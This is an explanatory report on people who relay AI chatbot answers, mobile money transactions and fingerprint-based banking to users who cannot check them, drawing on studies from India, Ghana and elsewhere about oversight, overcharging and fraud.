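# Human intermediaries between AI systems and users who cannot check the outputs

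## The person between an AI system and its user

Many people use artificial intelligence (AI) only through another person. A health worker, shopkeeper or caseworker enters the question, reads the answer and passes it on to the person it concerns, who may never touch the device. Researchers call this intermediated use. The intermediary operates the system, and the user is the person the result is for. Intermediated use is common in low- and middle-income countries, where many people don't own a suitable device, cannot read the interface or have never learned to operate it.

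In 2024 a community health worker, a local worker with limited medical training who gives basic care and advice, visited an anaemic pregnant woman in Salumbar district, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The woman wanted to know what to eat. The health worker asked ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot, which listed lentils, rice, egg and fish, and she passed this on at once. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports the visit as an example of growing reliance on the chatbot. At first, the health workers in the study tested it on questions they could already answer, and checked its replies in handbooks or with a superior. Over time they double-checked less and less.

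The dietary advice sounds harmless and was probably right, but the woman had no way to tell, and the health worker may not have had one either. If the advice had been wrong, who could have noticed and done something about it?

### Four parties and three jobs

Four parties were involved in that answer. OpenAI, the AI developer, trained GPT-4, the language model that writes ASHABot's replies. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system into service and engages or directs the intermediaries. In Salumbar, Khushi Baby and the Government of India shared that role. Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the chatbot with Microsoft Research, and the government pays the health workers by the task. The intermediary was the health worker, one of India's nearly one million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), who each receive three to four weeks of initial training and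 serve about 1,000 people. The user was the pregnant woman.

The user asks the ASHA a question aloud, and the ASHA sends it as a message. Software retrieves passages from a collection of documents that doctors have curated, and GPT-4 composes an answer from them. If the documents don't contain an answer, the system forwards the question to several Auxiliary Nurse-Midwives (ANMs), the more highly trained workers who supervise ASHAs. The ASHA then tells the user the answer as she understood it. Khushi Baby and the researchers receive a log of the messages, but it doesn't include what the ASHA said in the woman's home.

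The intermediary does three jobs. She operates the system, entering questions and retrieving answers. She filters, deciding what to ask, what to pass on and how to word both. And she vouches for the answer, using her own standing to make the user willing to act on it.

Intermediaries can filter questions as well as answers. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she assumed that the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. Another held back questions about domestic violence because she feared someone would trace them to her. Intermediaries can also vouch for an answer. When two village women worried that a contraceptive injection would leave them infertile, their ASHA explained that the side effects were temporary and showed them the chatbot's answer on her phone, and both women came for the injection the next morning.

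A person who operates the system well may still be poor at filtering its answers. Khushi Baby's field worker taught ASHAs to use ASHABot in sessions of about 15 minutes, but recognising a wrong medical answer takes medical knowledge, which the ASHAs were already short of. The most active ASHA in the study, who sent 555 messages, disagreed with the chatbot twice. It recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while she believed in taking them at night after food. She asked her ANM, who sided with her. She also dismissed the chatbot's answer that an ASHA's duties include helping victims of violence get medical care and legal aid. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the chatbot was right both times.

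None of the other 17 ASHAs whom the researchers interviewed reported any inconsistency in its answers, though there probably were some. In a pilot, field workers had marked 9 of 299 substantive answers as inaccurate. At that rate, about forty of the roughly 1,350 answers that ASHAs received to clinical questions would have been wrong. The rate in the field may well have been lower, because the team fixed some of the causes after the pilot.

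### Why the user cannot check

Research on intermediated use is much older than chatbots. In *Understanding and designing for intermediated information tasks in India*, Parikh and Ghosh (2006) distinguished primary users, who have the device and the skill, from "secondary users", who reach information only through primary users. The primary user's choices about what to look up and what to relay limit what the secondary user can seek. The primary user may also have more power, and the secondary user might never know what else was available. The University of Washington's *Computing and the Developing World* (2008) lists Parikh's classification of such tasks, which includes "dominated" alongside "cooperative", "intermediated" and "indirect".

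Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010) took a more hopeful view in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*. In their fieldwork in two Bangalore slums, skilled neighbours and relatives helped people use technology they would otherwise have gone without. They described three forms of help. In proximate enabling, the helper enters the user's intention into the device, for instance by dialling a number so that the user can talk. In proximate translation, the helper interprets what the device shows, as when a child reads out a text message. In surrogate usage, the form the ASHA's visit took, the helper does both, which leaves the user with the least information of the three.

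Helpers in a shop or clinic also have their own aims. For *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya*, Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues (2025) held workshops with pharmacy staff and with young women aged 15 to 24. They found that pharmacists' personal beliefs, interests and priorities sometimes differed from those of the women they advised.

What the user lacks in most of these accounts is access or skill, and often she can check the result once she has it. Raghunath, Metzger and colleagues (2024), in *eKichabi v2*, trained shopkeepers in rural Tanzania to search a phone directory of 9,833 agricultural businesses for farmers without smartphones. A farmer who gets a wrong number finds out on dialling it. Advice from a chatbot is harder to check, for up to four reasons at once:

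- Literacy or language. The user may be unable to read the answer, or may not speak the language it is in. ASHABot works in Hindi, and 16 of the 18 interviewed ASHAs also spoke Mewari, so some home visits probably involve translation as well. Audio in the user's own language would remove this obstacle.
- No access to the device or the record. The conversation sits on the ASHA's phone, and often not for long, since many ASHAs regularly deleted their chats to free up storage. A copy for the user would help here.
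- No expertise. A woman who can read the whole answer still cannot tell whether it is the right advice for anaemia in pregnancy. She would need a second opinion from somebody qualified.
- No later evidence. If her blood count improves, iron tablets may have done it. If it doesn't, the diet may still have been the right one. Only records covering many patients could settle the matter, and she will never see those.

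Giving users access to the record removes only one of the obstacles to checking an AI system's output. The chatbot's answer about the injection persuaded the two women who read it, but they were no better able to judge whether it was true. Such access can make a user more confident without making her better at catching mistakes.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for repairs and medical treatment. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a good whose quality buyers can't be sure of even after consuming it. The term extended an older classification of goods by what buyers know and when. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older types with petrol, whose characteristics everybody knows, clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying,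 and wine, which buyers can judge after drinking it.

Car repair is the usual example of an information asymmetry, in which one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but only the mechanic knows whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit this asymmetry. The expert can provide less than the customer needs (undertreatment), provide more (overtreatment), or provide a cheap service and bill for an expensive one (overcharging).

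A small model shows how much damage the asymmetry can do. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard version in which each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. If nothing constrains the experts, a selfish one always gives the cheap treatment, which leaves every big problem unsolved, and charges the higher of his two listed prices. Customers foresee this. They expect to gain 10 half the time and always pay the price, so a visit is worth 5 minus the price on average, compared with 1.6 for staying at home. If prices are whole numbers, customers will pay at most 3, and competition pushes the price down to that level. The customer then ends up with an average of 2 and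 the expert with 1, for a total of 3, whereas correct treatment for everyone would have produced 6.

Two rules can improve on this. Verifiability lets the customer see which treatment the expert carried out, and liability requires the expert to solve the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use the example of a dishonest garage to show that each rule prevents only some kinds of fraud. If customers pay only when the car works but cannot see the repair, the garage will do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If customers ask for the replaced part, the garage can no longer bill for work it hasn't done, but it can still replace parts that were fine. When Erlei ran the market with people on both sides, verifiability had no effect on overall efficiency, while liability improved it.

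These models fit AI advice imperfectly because their experts always know the right treatment. Erlei's experts receive a free diagnosis that is always correct. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention experts who differ in ability, but leave them out of their model as less specific to credence goods. A wrong treatment in these models therefore means that someone cheated. An ASHA, however, can pass on a wrong answer in good faith, and rules against cheating will not prevent that.

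### Three powers of oversight

Whether one person oversees another depends on three powers: seeing what the other did, judging whether it was right, and stopping or punishing it if it was not. Verifiability lets the customer see what was done. Liability provides a punishment and partly makes up for a customer's inability to judge the work, because the customer only has to notice that the car still won't start. Liability can't make up for that inability when no evidence appears later, as with the pregnant woman's diet.

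To punish an expert for cheating, customers must also be able to recognise that expert later. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) includes a 16-round version of the same market, with a condition in which customers cannot recognise individual experts from one round to the next, so a customer who has been cheated cannot avoid the expert responsible.

How much transparency helps customers seems to depend on what they can see. Seeing the treatment had not helped them, but seeing the expert's aim did in another of Erlei's experiments. Human experts in that experiment could let a language model make their pricing and treatment decisions and choose its objective, such as their own profit or the total gain to both sides. These markets outperformed those with humans alone only when customers could see the objective. The result applies only loosely to health workers,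 because these were abstract games with small stakes and a health worker doesn't set her chatbot's objective.

In Salumbar, nobody could see, judge and intervene at every step from question to advice. The woman saw only what the ASHA told her. She could ignore it, but had no way to judge it. The ASHA saw the full answer and could hold it back, but had limited ability to tell when she should. The ANMs had 18 months of training and were better placed to judge (though one was wrong about the iron tablets), but the researchers had kept the ASHAs' chats from their supervisors so that the ASHAs would ask freely. Khushi Baby and the researchers could read every exchange, had doctors to assess it and could correct the chatbot's documents, but they could not hear what was said in the home.

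### Mobile money agents and business correspondents

AI systems have not had human intermediaries for long, so there is little direct evidence about them. Two older services have a similar structure and a longer record. One is mobile money, which lets people keep and send money through a phone network. Its agents are shopkeepers and kiosk operators who convert cash into electronic balances and back. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) describes how this works in Ghana. Agents open accounts, take deposits and pay out withdrawals for a commission. The provider sets all fees in advance and forbids agents to change them, but it has only a limited view of what happens at the counter. Agents must complete official training on the fees, while customers learn little or nothing about them when they sign up. Many agents charge more than the official fee. Customers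 often need an agent, and Annan cites an estimate that about a third of customers in Tanzania, Uganda and Bangladesh cannot carry out their own transactions.

India's business correspondents (BCs) are people or companies that act as a bank's agents, providing basic banking outside its branches. Many of their customers use the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), which lets them access their bank accounts with an identity number and a fingerprint on the agent's device. The agent holds the device, including its screen.

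Both services, like the ASHA's visit, involve a remote system, a paid local person who operates it, and a customer who depends on that person. In *Data Collection and Information Management for Rural Development*, Parikh describes local agents as a common way to deliver rural services, including microfinance, primary health care, agriculture and retail supply. The same person can do both kinds of work, since the shopkeepers whom Raghunath and colleagues trained to search the farm directory were mobile money agents.

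The comparison is weakest on the ability to judge, because official fees are published and correct dietary advice has no equivalent list. Annan could send trained auditors to make real transactions and compare the charge with the published tariff, and a customer with a price list could do the same. To test ASHABot on 50 questions, Ramjee and colleagues had to collect reference answers from doctors, from the nursing graduates who supervise ANMs, and from ANMs. An automated comparison scored the chatbot's accuracy at 88 percent against the doctors' answers, 94 percent against the nursing graduates' and 96 percent against the ANMs'. With so few questions the differences may be noise, but the researchers had no single set of correct answers to check against. Even the official documents could not serve as one, because three of the nine inaccurate answers in the pilot came from discrepancies, such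 as inconsistent dosages, in government-approved material.

The intermediary's knowledge also differs. A mobile money agent who has had the official training knows when he is overcharging, and a customer who learns the true fee then knows as much about it as he does. The ASHA who rejected the advice on iron tablets sincerely thought the chatbot was wrong, and so did the supervisor she asked to check it.

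## Overcharging by mobile money agents and what reduced it

MTN has about 90 percent of Ghana's mobile money market. It expects new agents to have a shop and GHS 4,000 (about $780) in starting capital, though some begin with less. Agents earn a commission from MTN on each transaction, plus whatever they charge above MTN's official fee.

When Annan studied these agents in 2019 and 2020, the fee was GHS 0.50 for transactions up to GHS 50, 1 percent of the value between GHS 50 and GHS 1,000, and GHS 10 above that. The official fee on a GHS 200 transaction was therefore GHS 2, but a customer who had never seen the schedule could not tell that an agent who asked for GHS 4 was charging double. Fees are also hard to guess from experience elsewhere. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Hidden Costs of Digital Finance* describes providers that charge flat, tiered or percentage fees, and many that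 put their prices deep in phone menus or don't post them online at all.

The agent's share of the fee is less clear. In the main study, Annan estimates an average daily profit of GHS 23 by taking 1 percent of the average agent's daily transactions of GHS 2,260, a calculation that treats the whole fee as the agent's. *Randomized Entry* (Annan 2025), a later study of the same business, puts the agent's share at 40 percent and the provider's at 60. On that split, the same agent would earn about GHS 9 a day. Agents also seem unsure of their share. ReFinD, a research initiative on digital finance, reports that MTN's agents often receive less commission on deposits than they expect and have asked for a clearer explanation.

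### What the audits found

Annan used auditors because customers who don't know the official fee can't reliably report overcharging. The auditors were local residents who visited agents in September and October 2019 with the research team's money and a short script. They carried out 12 variants of deposits, withdrawals and account openings, and recorded each charge on a tablet afterwards, out of the agent's sight.

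Agents overcharged on 22 percent of the 663 transactions. The average overcharge was GHS 3.3, or 82 percent of the official fee. Most of it happened in over-the-counter transactions, in which the customer pays cash to use somebody else's account and has little to verify. (India's AePS customers, who use the agent's device, are in a similar position, with fraud as an added risk.)

This method may overstate overcharging if agents treat strangers worse than regulars. Annan thinks they are unlikely to, partly because a stranger might know the official fee and so be riskier to cheat. Customers in the study area also reported that 70 percent of their latest transactions were with agents who were neither relatives nor friends. The true rate is somewhat below 22 percent if agents spare relatives and friends, and above it if they are more careful with strangers.

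Annan also asked agents and customers for the official fees on transactions of GHS 200 and GHS 1,200. The median customer was right 42 percent of the time and the median agent 80 percent. When Annan paid for correct answers, the agents' score rose to 95 percent and the customers' score did not change. Agents' ignorance of the fees can therefore explain only a small part of the overcharging.

About 62 percent of customers said they distrusted agents, and 59 percent believed that agents had overcharged them. Annan interprets the 59 percent as a misperception, because the audits found overcharging in only 22 percent of transactions. *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, restates the figure as a belief that 59 percent of transactions are overcharged.

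But a share of customers is not directly comparable to a share of transactions. If agents overcharge on 22 percent of transactions at random, 63 percent of customers will have been overcharged at least once after four transactions. It is also unclear what the 59 percent covers. In an appendix table, roughly 60 percent of customers report some attempted fraud, but only about 30 percent say that an agent ever overcharged them or that someone used their account without permission. The customers may have been fairly accurate about how common cheating was, but unable to tell when it was happening to them.

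### Why honesty did not pay

Most agents (81 percent) said that a good reputation mattered to them, but an honest agent can't win business from customers' widespread distrust of agents, because customers can't tell that he is honest. A customer who pays him GHS 2 when a nearby agent would have charged GHS 4 doesn't know that GHS 2 is correct, and may still suspect that it is too much. The honest agent therefore gives up the extra income without gaining business.

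Annan formalises this in a model, in which an agent charges honestly only when

V × D × (2B − 1) > G

G is what the agent can expect to gain by overcharging, allowing for the chance that the customer reports him. V is what his customers' good opinion is worth to him, and B is the probability they already assign to his being honest. D is how much their opinion of him depends on what he does. If customers can't tell an honest charge from an inflated one, D is zero, so the left side is zero however much he values his reputation.

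The condition also fails whenever B is below one half, which, taken literally, would rule out honesty in these markets. In the markets that received no information, only 31 percent of customers thought agents were not overcharging them, yet agents there charged the correct fee about 70 percent of the time. Annan calls the model's predictions "highly stylized", and the model is more useful for explaining why D matters than for predicting how many agents will cheat.

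Agents would be better off as a group if they all charged the official fee, because customers would use the service more, but each agent gains by overcharging if the others don't change their behaviour. Annan also found that agents underestimated the benefits of honesty. In a follow-up, 58 agents were good at predicting how better information would affect prices but bad at predicting how it would affect the volume of business. Those agents and 29 of the provider's managers ranked uninformed customers first among nine possible reasons for overcharging, followed by low commissions.

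### Prices, a complaint line, or both

Annan then tested whether information could change this in 130 separate local markets, each made up of one randomly chosen agent and nearby households. The researchers taught customers the official fees for common transactions in 31 markets, gave them a toll-free number for reporting agents in 32, and did both in 35. In the other 32, they visited but provided neither. They made three visits between October and December 2019, left printed copies, and gave every agent the same information as his customers. Auditors returned in August 2020, about eight months after the last visit, and each agent was assigned different auditors from before so that nobody would recognise them.

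In the markets without information, agents now overcharged on 29 percent of transactions. The rate was 21 percentage points (72 percent) lower across the three programmes combined. The average overcharge across all transactions, including those with no overcharge, fell from GHS 0.78 to about GHS 0.23. The table gives each programme's estimate, in percentage points, beside the level in markets without information.

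| Outcome | Fees only | Complaint line only | Both | Level without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions overcharged | −18.4 | −21.7 | −21.2 | 29.4% |
| Customers who think agents are not overcharging them | +10.7 | −4.5 | +12.6 | 31.4% |
| Customers who saved through mobile money in the last month | +4.7 | +4.2 | +13.1 | 62.2% |
| Customers who had an unexpected shock they could not pay for | −9.9 | −1.5 | −8.5 | 89.5% |

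The estimates don't support any ranking of the programmes, although Annan writes that the combined one reduced overcharging most. They come from 335 audited transactions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the three programmes together runs from 4 to 38 points. The effects of the two kinds of information also could not have been additive, because separately they sum to 40 points and overcharging could fall by only 29.

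The programmes had different effects on customers' beliefs. Customers who learned the fees became more likely to think agents were honest, but those who received only the complaint number did not, although their agents had improved just as much. This makes sense if customers need to know the fee to notice that they are paying it. Savings rose most among customers who had both kinds of information, and J-PAL concludes that the two complement each other. That seems right for customers' confidence and saving, but either one alone reduced overcharging about as much as both together.

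Other agents in the same villages also overcharged less, although the researchers had not given them or their customers the information. In Annan's paper, their overcharging fell by nearly 22 percentage points from 28 percent, as much as that of the treated agents. J-PAL reports a fall of 15 points, and in VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025), an interview with Annan, the effect is about half that on treated agents. In all three accounts, informing some customers protected others. An agent who knows that some customers have learned the prices can't easily tell which ones.

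### What happened to the agents' income

Total daily sales were also higher in the informed markets, by 52 percent, according to reports from 107 agents (confidence interval about 14 to 90 percent). This total counts mobile money transactions at their full value and includes the groceries, phone credit and other goods sold by agents who also run a shop.

Agents in the programme handled more mobile money transactions but made about the same profit from them. Annan calculates that an agent without the programme took GHS 1.70 in fees and overcharges on every GHS 100 and handled about GHS 800 a day, which makes GHS 13.60 a day. An agent with the programme took GHS 1.10 per GHS 100 on about GHS 1,250 a day, or GHS 13.75.

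This calculation again assumes that the agent keeps the whole official fee. If he keeps only the 40 percent reported in *Randomized Entry*, honesty lowers his mobile money income from GHS 8.80 a day to GHS 6.25, a drop of more than a quarter. Sales in the rest of his shop, which rose by GHS 133 a day, may have made up for this. At the 26 percent profit margin that Annan measured on such goods, the extra sales would bring in about GHS 35 a day, far more than he lost. Because that margin comes from similar shops in a later year, this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that honesty may pay mainly for agents who have something else to sell. Consistent with this, Annan found that overcharging fell mainly among agents with a second line of business.

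The provider stood to gain from the extra transactions, and the programme cost only about $4 per person. Yet most of the managers Annan asked expected it to have no effect, and they considered rural information campaigns expensive.

### What the experiment cannot separate

In every informed market, the agent knew that his customers had the information. The experiment therefore can't show whether overcharging fell because customers started to question charges or because agents expected them to. Separating these explanations would have required some markets where customers were informed but the agent didn't know, and others where customers weren't informed but the agent believed they were. The untreated agents provide a little evidence, since the research team hadn't briefed them, but they could have heard about the programme from neighbours.

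The evidence that customers detected overcharging is weak. In markets without the information programmes, customers were less likely to suspect overcharging where auditors had found it. With the programmes, customers were only slightly more likely to suspect it where auditors had found it. This was a large improvement in customers' accuracy, as Annan says, but from a very poor starting point.

The complaint line reduced overcharging among customers who had not learned the official fees and so often couldn't have known when to report an agent. The threat of being reported seems to have worked because agents knew when they were overcharging. A complaint line would not deter an intermediary who passes on a wrong AI answer without knowing it is wrong.

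The experiment also can't separate the effects of the different penalties an agent might have feared, which according to Annan ranged from lost customers and a warning from the provider to the loss of his licence. And printing a number on a leaflet doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond. For *Transaction Cost Index*, Adams, Annan and colleagues (2025) sent common questions to mobile money providers' customer care across 16 countries. They got no answer to 38 percent of their emails and 28 percent of their phone queries, though they tried each method only about two dozen times.

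### The price of getting caught

An agent who cares only about money will overcharge when the gain is larger than the chance of getting caught times the penalty. The average overcharge is GHS 3.3. If the chance of getting caught is 2 percent, deterring an overcharge of that size takes a penalty of at least GHS 165, about a week's profit at GHS 23 a day. If the chance is 20 percent, GHS 16.5 is enough, which is less than a day's profit. Both probabilities are illustrative.

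Even a 2 percent chance of being caught for each overcharge is probably too high for the markets as Annan first found them. If a typical transaction is GHS 100, as Annan assumes, the average agent handles about 23 a day and overcharges on five of them. At 2 percent, someone would catch him every ten days on average. Losing his licence would also cost him far more than a week's profit. If it cost him a hundred days' profit, or GHS 2,300, a one-in-700 chance of losing it for each overcharge would be enough to deter him. Many agents overcharged anyway, which suggests they thought the risk was even smaller.

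Telling customers the fee makes an agent who overcharges more likely to be caught, and a complaint line can raise both that chance and the penalty. A higher commission also raises the penalty, because a better-paid agent loses more income if he loses his licence. Fines have a practical limit, because an agent who really earns GHS 9 a day would need about 18 days' earnings to pay a GHS 165 fine.

### More agents

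Customers can also penalize agents who overcharge by switching to another, if one is available. In *Randomized Entry*, Annan tested the effect of giving customers more agents to choose from. MTN had stopped taking on new agents in Ghana, but Annan persuaded it and a second provider, GCB, to make an exception for the experiment. The study covered 136 localities, each with about 5,000 people and four or five agents. In spring 2023, before the experiment began, agents there overcharged on more than 30 percent of transactions.

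The researchers listed about five suitable shops in each locality. A third of the localities got no new agent, a third got one and a third got three, all chosen at random from the listed shops. In all, 170 shops began offering mobile money. At the next audit, at least 29 weeks later, existing agents overcharged 35 percent less in localities with new agents than in localities without them. The new agents overcharged 28 percent less than existing agents in the same localities.

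Annan reports a net fall of 50 percent. This figure combines both differences, so it compares new agents with agents in localities where no new agent entered. Most agents in the treated localities were existing ones, who improved by less. If all agents in those localities are weighted equally, the average fall was probably closer to 40 percent, which is still large for an intervention that gave customers no information about fees.

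Factors besides competition may help explain why the new agents were more honest. They had just been trained, and the providers' staff had put up stickers or price lists in their shops. They also had established businesses to protect. Annan says in the VoxDev interview that an agent who sells rice and gets a bad reputation will lose rice customers too.

After the new agents arrived, customers noticed that agents were overcharging less, but they did not trust them more. The researchers measured trust with surveys and with a game in which a customer received GHS 40 and chose how much to send to an anonymous local agent. The researchers tripled that amount, and the agent decided how much to return. Customers sent about half before the new agents arrived. They did not send more afterwards, nor did they describe agents as more honest. Perhaps customers thought that agents were behaving better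 only because they had to.

### Who pays too much

The risk of being overcharged varied with the gender of both agent and customer. For the unpublished manuscript *Gender and Financial Misconduct*, Annan (2022) randomly matched trained customers with agents across Eastern Ghana, so that neither side's choice of whom to deal with could distort the comparison. Agents overcharged on 27 percent of transactions. Women agents were 10 percentage points more likely than male agents to overcharge, and women customers were 41 to 55 percent more likely than similar men to pay too much.

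Compared with a man buying from a man, the risk of overcharging was 13 points higher for a man buying from a woman, 15 points higher for a woman buying from a man and 20 points higher for a woman buying from a woman. Annan found that agents thought women knew less about finance, which would make them seem safer to cheat. Women agents had lower incomes than male agents and depended more on the extra money. Both explanations fit the arithmetic above, in which overcharging depends on how likely the agent thinks getting caught is and how much the agent needs the money.

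This pattern may not hold elsewhere. In audits by Adams and colleagues in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda, women and men were about equally likely to pay too much. In Uganda, where overcharging was most common, the rates were 11.0 percent for women and 13.3 percent for men, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Overcharging in other countries

Older comparisons between countries relied on customers' memories. In surveys that Annan cites from 2021, 3 percent of customers in Kenya, 33 percent in Uganda and 42 percent in Nigeria reported overcharging. Adams and colleagues instead had local customers make about 1,500 visits to agents in each of three countries between August and October 2023. Agents overcharged on 0.3 percent of transactions in Tanzania, 1.1 percent in Bangladesh and 12.1 percent in Uganda.

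These rates are much lower than experts had expected. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Two Years of Measuring the Real Costs of Digital Financial Services* reports that experts predicted overcharging on 32 percent of transactions, while the project measured 10 percent in its first year. For withdrawals alone, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Uncovering the True Costs of Mobile Money Services* gives first-year rates of 19 percent in Tanzania, 18 percent in Bangladesh and 11 percent in Uganda. Overcharging appears to have nearly disappeared in two of these countries after that. Some of the fall may be real, but a change of method makes it impossible to say how much. The first year combined exit interviews, professional auditors and local customers, while the second used local customers alone.

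The second-year audits also showed no consistent link between displaying a price list and overcharging less. Nearly all agents in Bangladesh displayed one (98 percent), compared with 78 percent in Tanzania and 64 percent in Uganda. Uganda had the fewest lists and the most overcharging, but Tanzania had both fewer lists and less overcharging than Bangladesh. Agents who had entered the market within the past year were slightly more likely than established ones to display a list, and twice as likely to state the fee unprompted, yet they overcharged on 8.2 percent of transactions, compared with 3.4 percent for established agents. These comparisons weren't randomised, so they don't contradict the Ghanaian experiment, but they do suggest that displaying a list does less to prevent overcharging than having customers who know the fee and agents who know that they do.

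Many honest mobile money agents don't post their fees, even though they may gain from customers knowing them. *Competition for Transparency* (Pizatella-Haswell, Gupta and Annan) describes a trial of ways to persuade them in 175 rural Ghanaian communities. In some communities, agents can collect an official poster. In others, agents who display it can also win GHS 200 in a monthly lottery. In one version of the lottery, a single chosen agent is certain to win if he displays the poster, and in another, all the local agents compete for the prize. In a further version, customers can also win by sending in photographs that show whether an agent has put the poster up.

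## Fraud, sales targets and liability in India's business correspondent networks

With AePS, India's fingerprint payment system, an agent can take money from a customer's bank account while her finger is on his scanner, and she may not find out for weeks. A mobile money customer in Ghana who pays too much at least knows how much she has paid.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, counted 1.21 billion AePS cash withdrawals in the financial year 2025–26. Its *Payment System Indicators* put their value at Rs 3.23 trillion, an average of about Rs 2,660 (roughly $30) each. Many customers are poorly placed to check their transactions. *State of Agent Banking in Himachal Pradesh* (Singh and Gupta, 2020), which drew on fieldwork in 301 locations, found that AePS was especially popular with women and with people who had low incomes or little schooling. It also suited elderly and visually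 impaired customers, who found it hard to carry a bank card or enter a PIN.

### From fingerprint to cash

The customer deals with a kiosk operator, often a shopkeeper. A private company, the corporate business correspondent (corporate BC), usually recruits and manages the operator for a bank. The customer's account may be at a different bank, since AePS works across banks. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the network that connects the two banks. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which keeps the national identity database, checks the fingerprints.

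| Step | What happens | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The operator signs in and gives his own fingerprint. | The person at the counter, but not whose login he is using |
| Request | The customer says what she wants. The operator enters her Aadhaar number, her bank, the type of transaction and the amount. | The screen, if he turns it towards her and she can read it |
| Fingerprint | The customer presses a finger on the scanner. | The scanner, but not what her fingerprint will authorise |
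| Approval | UIDAI checks the fingerprint and the customer's bank debits her account. | Nothing |
| Result | The operator's device shows whether the transaction succeeded. | Usually only what the operator tells her |
| Payout | The operator hands over cash and a receipt, and the customer's bank sends a text message. | The cash, the receipt if she can read it, and the message if the bank has her current number |

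The operator pays the customer from his own cash, and the system credits his account with whatever it debits from the customer's. He can therefore debit more than he hands over and keep the difference.

### How operators cheat at each step

MicroSave Consulting's *Frauds—the Achilles’ heel of AePS transactions?* reports that some operators sell their logins for up to Rs 10,000 (about $120), which lets buyers make fraudulent withdrawals in the operator's name. Operators must now give a fingerprint for every transaction, which should make a sold login harder to use, but MicroSave found no data on whether it does.

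An operator can also enter a larger withdrawal than the customer requested. If she asks for Rs 2,000, he can type Rs 3,000, hand her Rs 2,000 and keep the rest. According to MicroSave, this works mostly on customers who can't read the receipt.

In another fraud, the operator tells the customer that a successful withdrawal has failed and asks her to try again. She presses her finger again, receives cash and a receipt for one withdrawal, and her account is debited for two. The lie is easy to believe because fingerprint checks often fail. Singh and Gupta found that operators had to repeat transactions when the scanner did not recognise a finger, and MicroSave gives a success rate of only 81 percent for fingerprints. At that rate, an honest operator would report a failure on about 19 percent of attempts, and one who lied about one in twenty successes would report a failure on about 23 percent,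 a difference no customer could notice.

An operator can also take a fingerprint for one stated purpose and use it for another. In 2022 a labourer in Haryana went to a State Bank of India kiosk to open savings accounts for himself and his relatives. He told the operator that they did not want any scheme that involved deductions. The operator had them press their fingers on the scanner many times, which the labourer assumed was part of opening the accounts. Article 14, an Indian news site that told his story in 2023, reports that the family put Rs 500 into each of three accounts. A few weeks later they found that Rs 342 had gone from each account to pay for two voluntary government insurance schemes, one for life insurance and one for accident insurance.

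The economist Jean Drèze told Article 14 that a scholarship fraud in Jharkhand, which *The Indian Express* exposed in 2020, had also relied on people who could not read giving their fingerprints without being clearly told why. He said corrupt middlemen worked with operators to divert pensions and public works wages in the same way.

### Why the records look valid

All these frauds leave a record of a real account, a registered terminal, a matching fingerprint and a completed payment, but the bank has no record of what the customer asked for or how much cash she received. The fingerprint is at best evidence that she was at the counter, not that she understood what she was authorising.

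Under NPCI's *Addendum to AePS Fraud Liability Guidelines* (2022), banks can report a transaction as fraud only if it succeeded, because a failed one moves no money. Reported frauds therefore look like valid transactions. Automatic checks catch some thefts by flagging unusual places, times and amounts, but they are unlikely to catch an operator who takes an extra Rs 500 from a regular customer at her usual kiosk during normal hours.

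Operators can also do the opposite and turn customers away. Policy Circle's *Business Correspondent network is failing financial inclusion*, an opinion piece, points out that banks record completed transactions but not refusals. An operator who doesn't want to serve someone can blame a failed fingerprint check and leave little record of the refusal.

MicroSave describes thieves who don't need the customer to be present. Some make silicone copies of fingerprints taken from sources such as land records, and others infect operators' phones to learn when a customer has checked her balance. The government told the upper house of parliament that, according to RBI, AePS fraud most often resulted from compromised Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints (Rajya Sabha, 2024). But the cases banks know about probably underrepresent cheating at the counter, because a customer whose operator took slightly too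 much may never notice, while one who finds a withdrawal made in a town she has never visited has an obvious reason to complain.

### How much fraud there is

The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), a written answer to parliament, gives the most recent official count. Banks reported 3,319 frauds involving AePS or other uses of Aadhaar in 2025–26. The amount involved was Rs 21.9 million, or about Rs 6,600 per fraud. These cases made up 55 percent of the digital payment frauds counted but 6 percent of the money. If all of them were AePS withdrawals, the rate would be one fraud per 365,000 withdrawals.

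That rate is almost certainly too low. Since July 2024, banks have had to report only payments they have concluded were frauds against banks, and an operator who cheats a customer may not meet that definition. The count also probably leaves out India's regional rural banks, because its totals match those in the Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), which excludes them. Above all, it leaves out cases where the customer never noticed the fraud or never complained.

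The figure for 2024–25 was only 366, but the ninefold increase is hard to interpret. Kashmir Life's *India’s Cyber Fraud Loss Crosses Rs 3,500 Cr in Five Years* reports that banks counted AePS frauds under internet banking until 2024, so some of the rise may come from banks getting used to the new category. Growth in the service can't explain it, since IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026) describes withdrawals as broadly stable since 2022.

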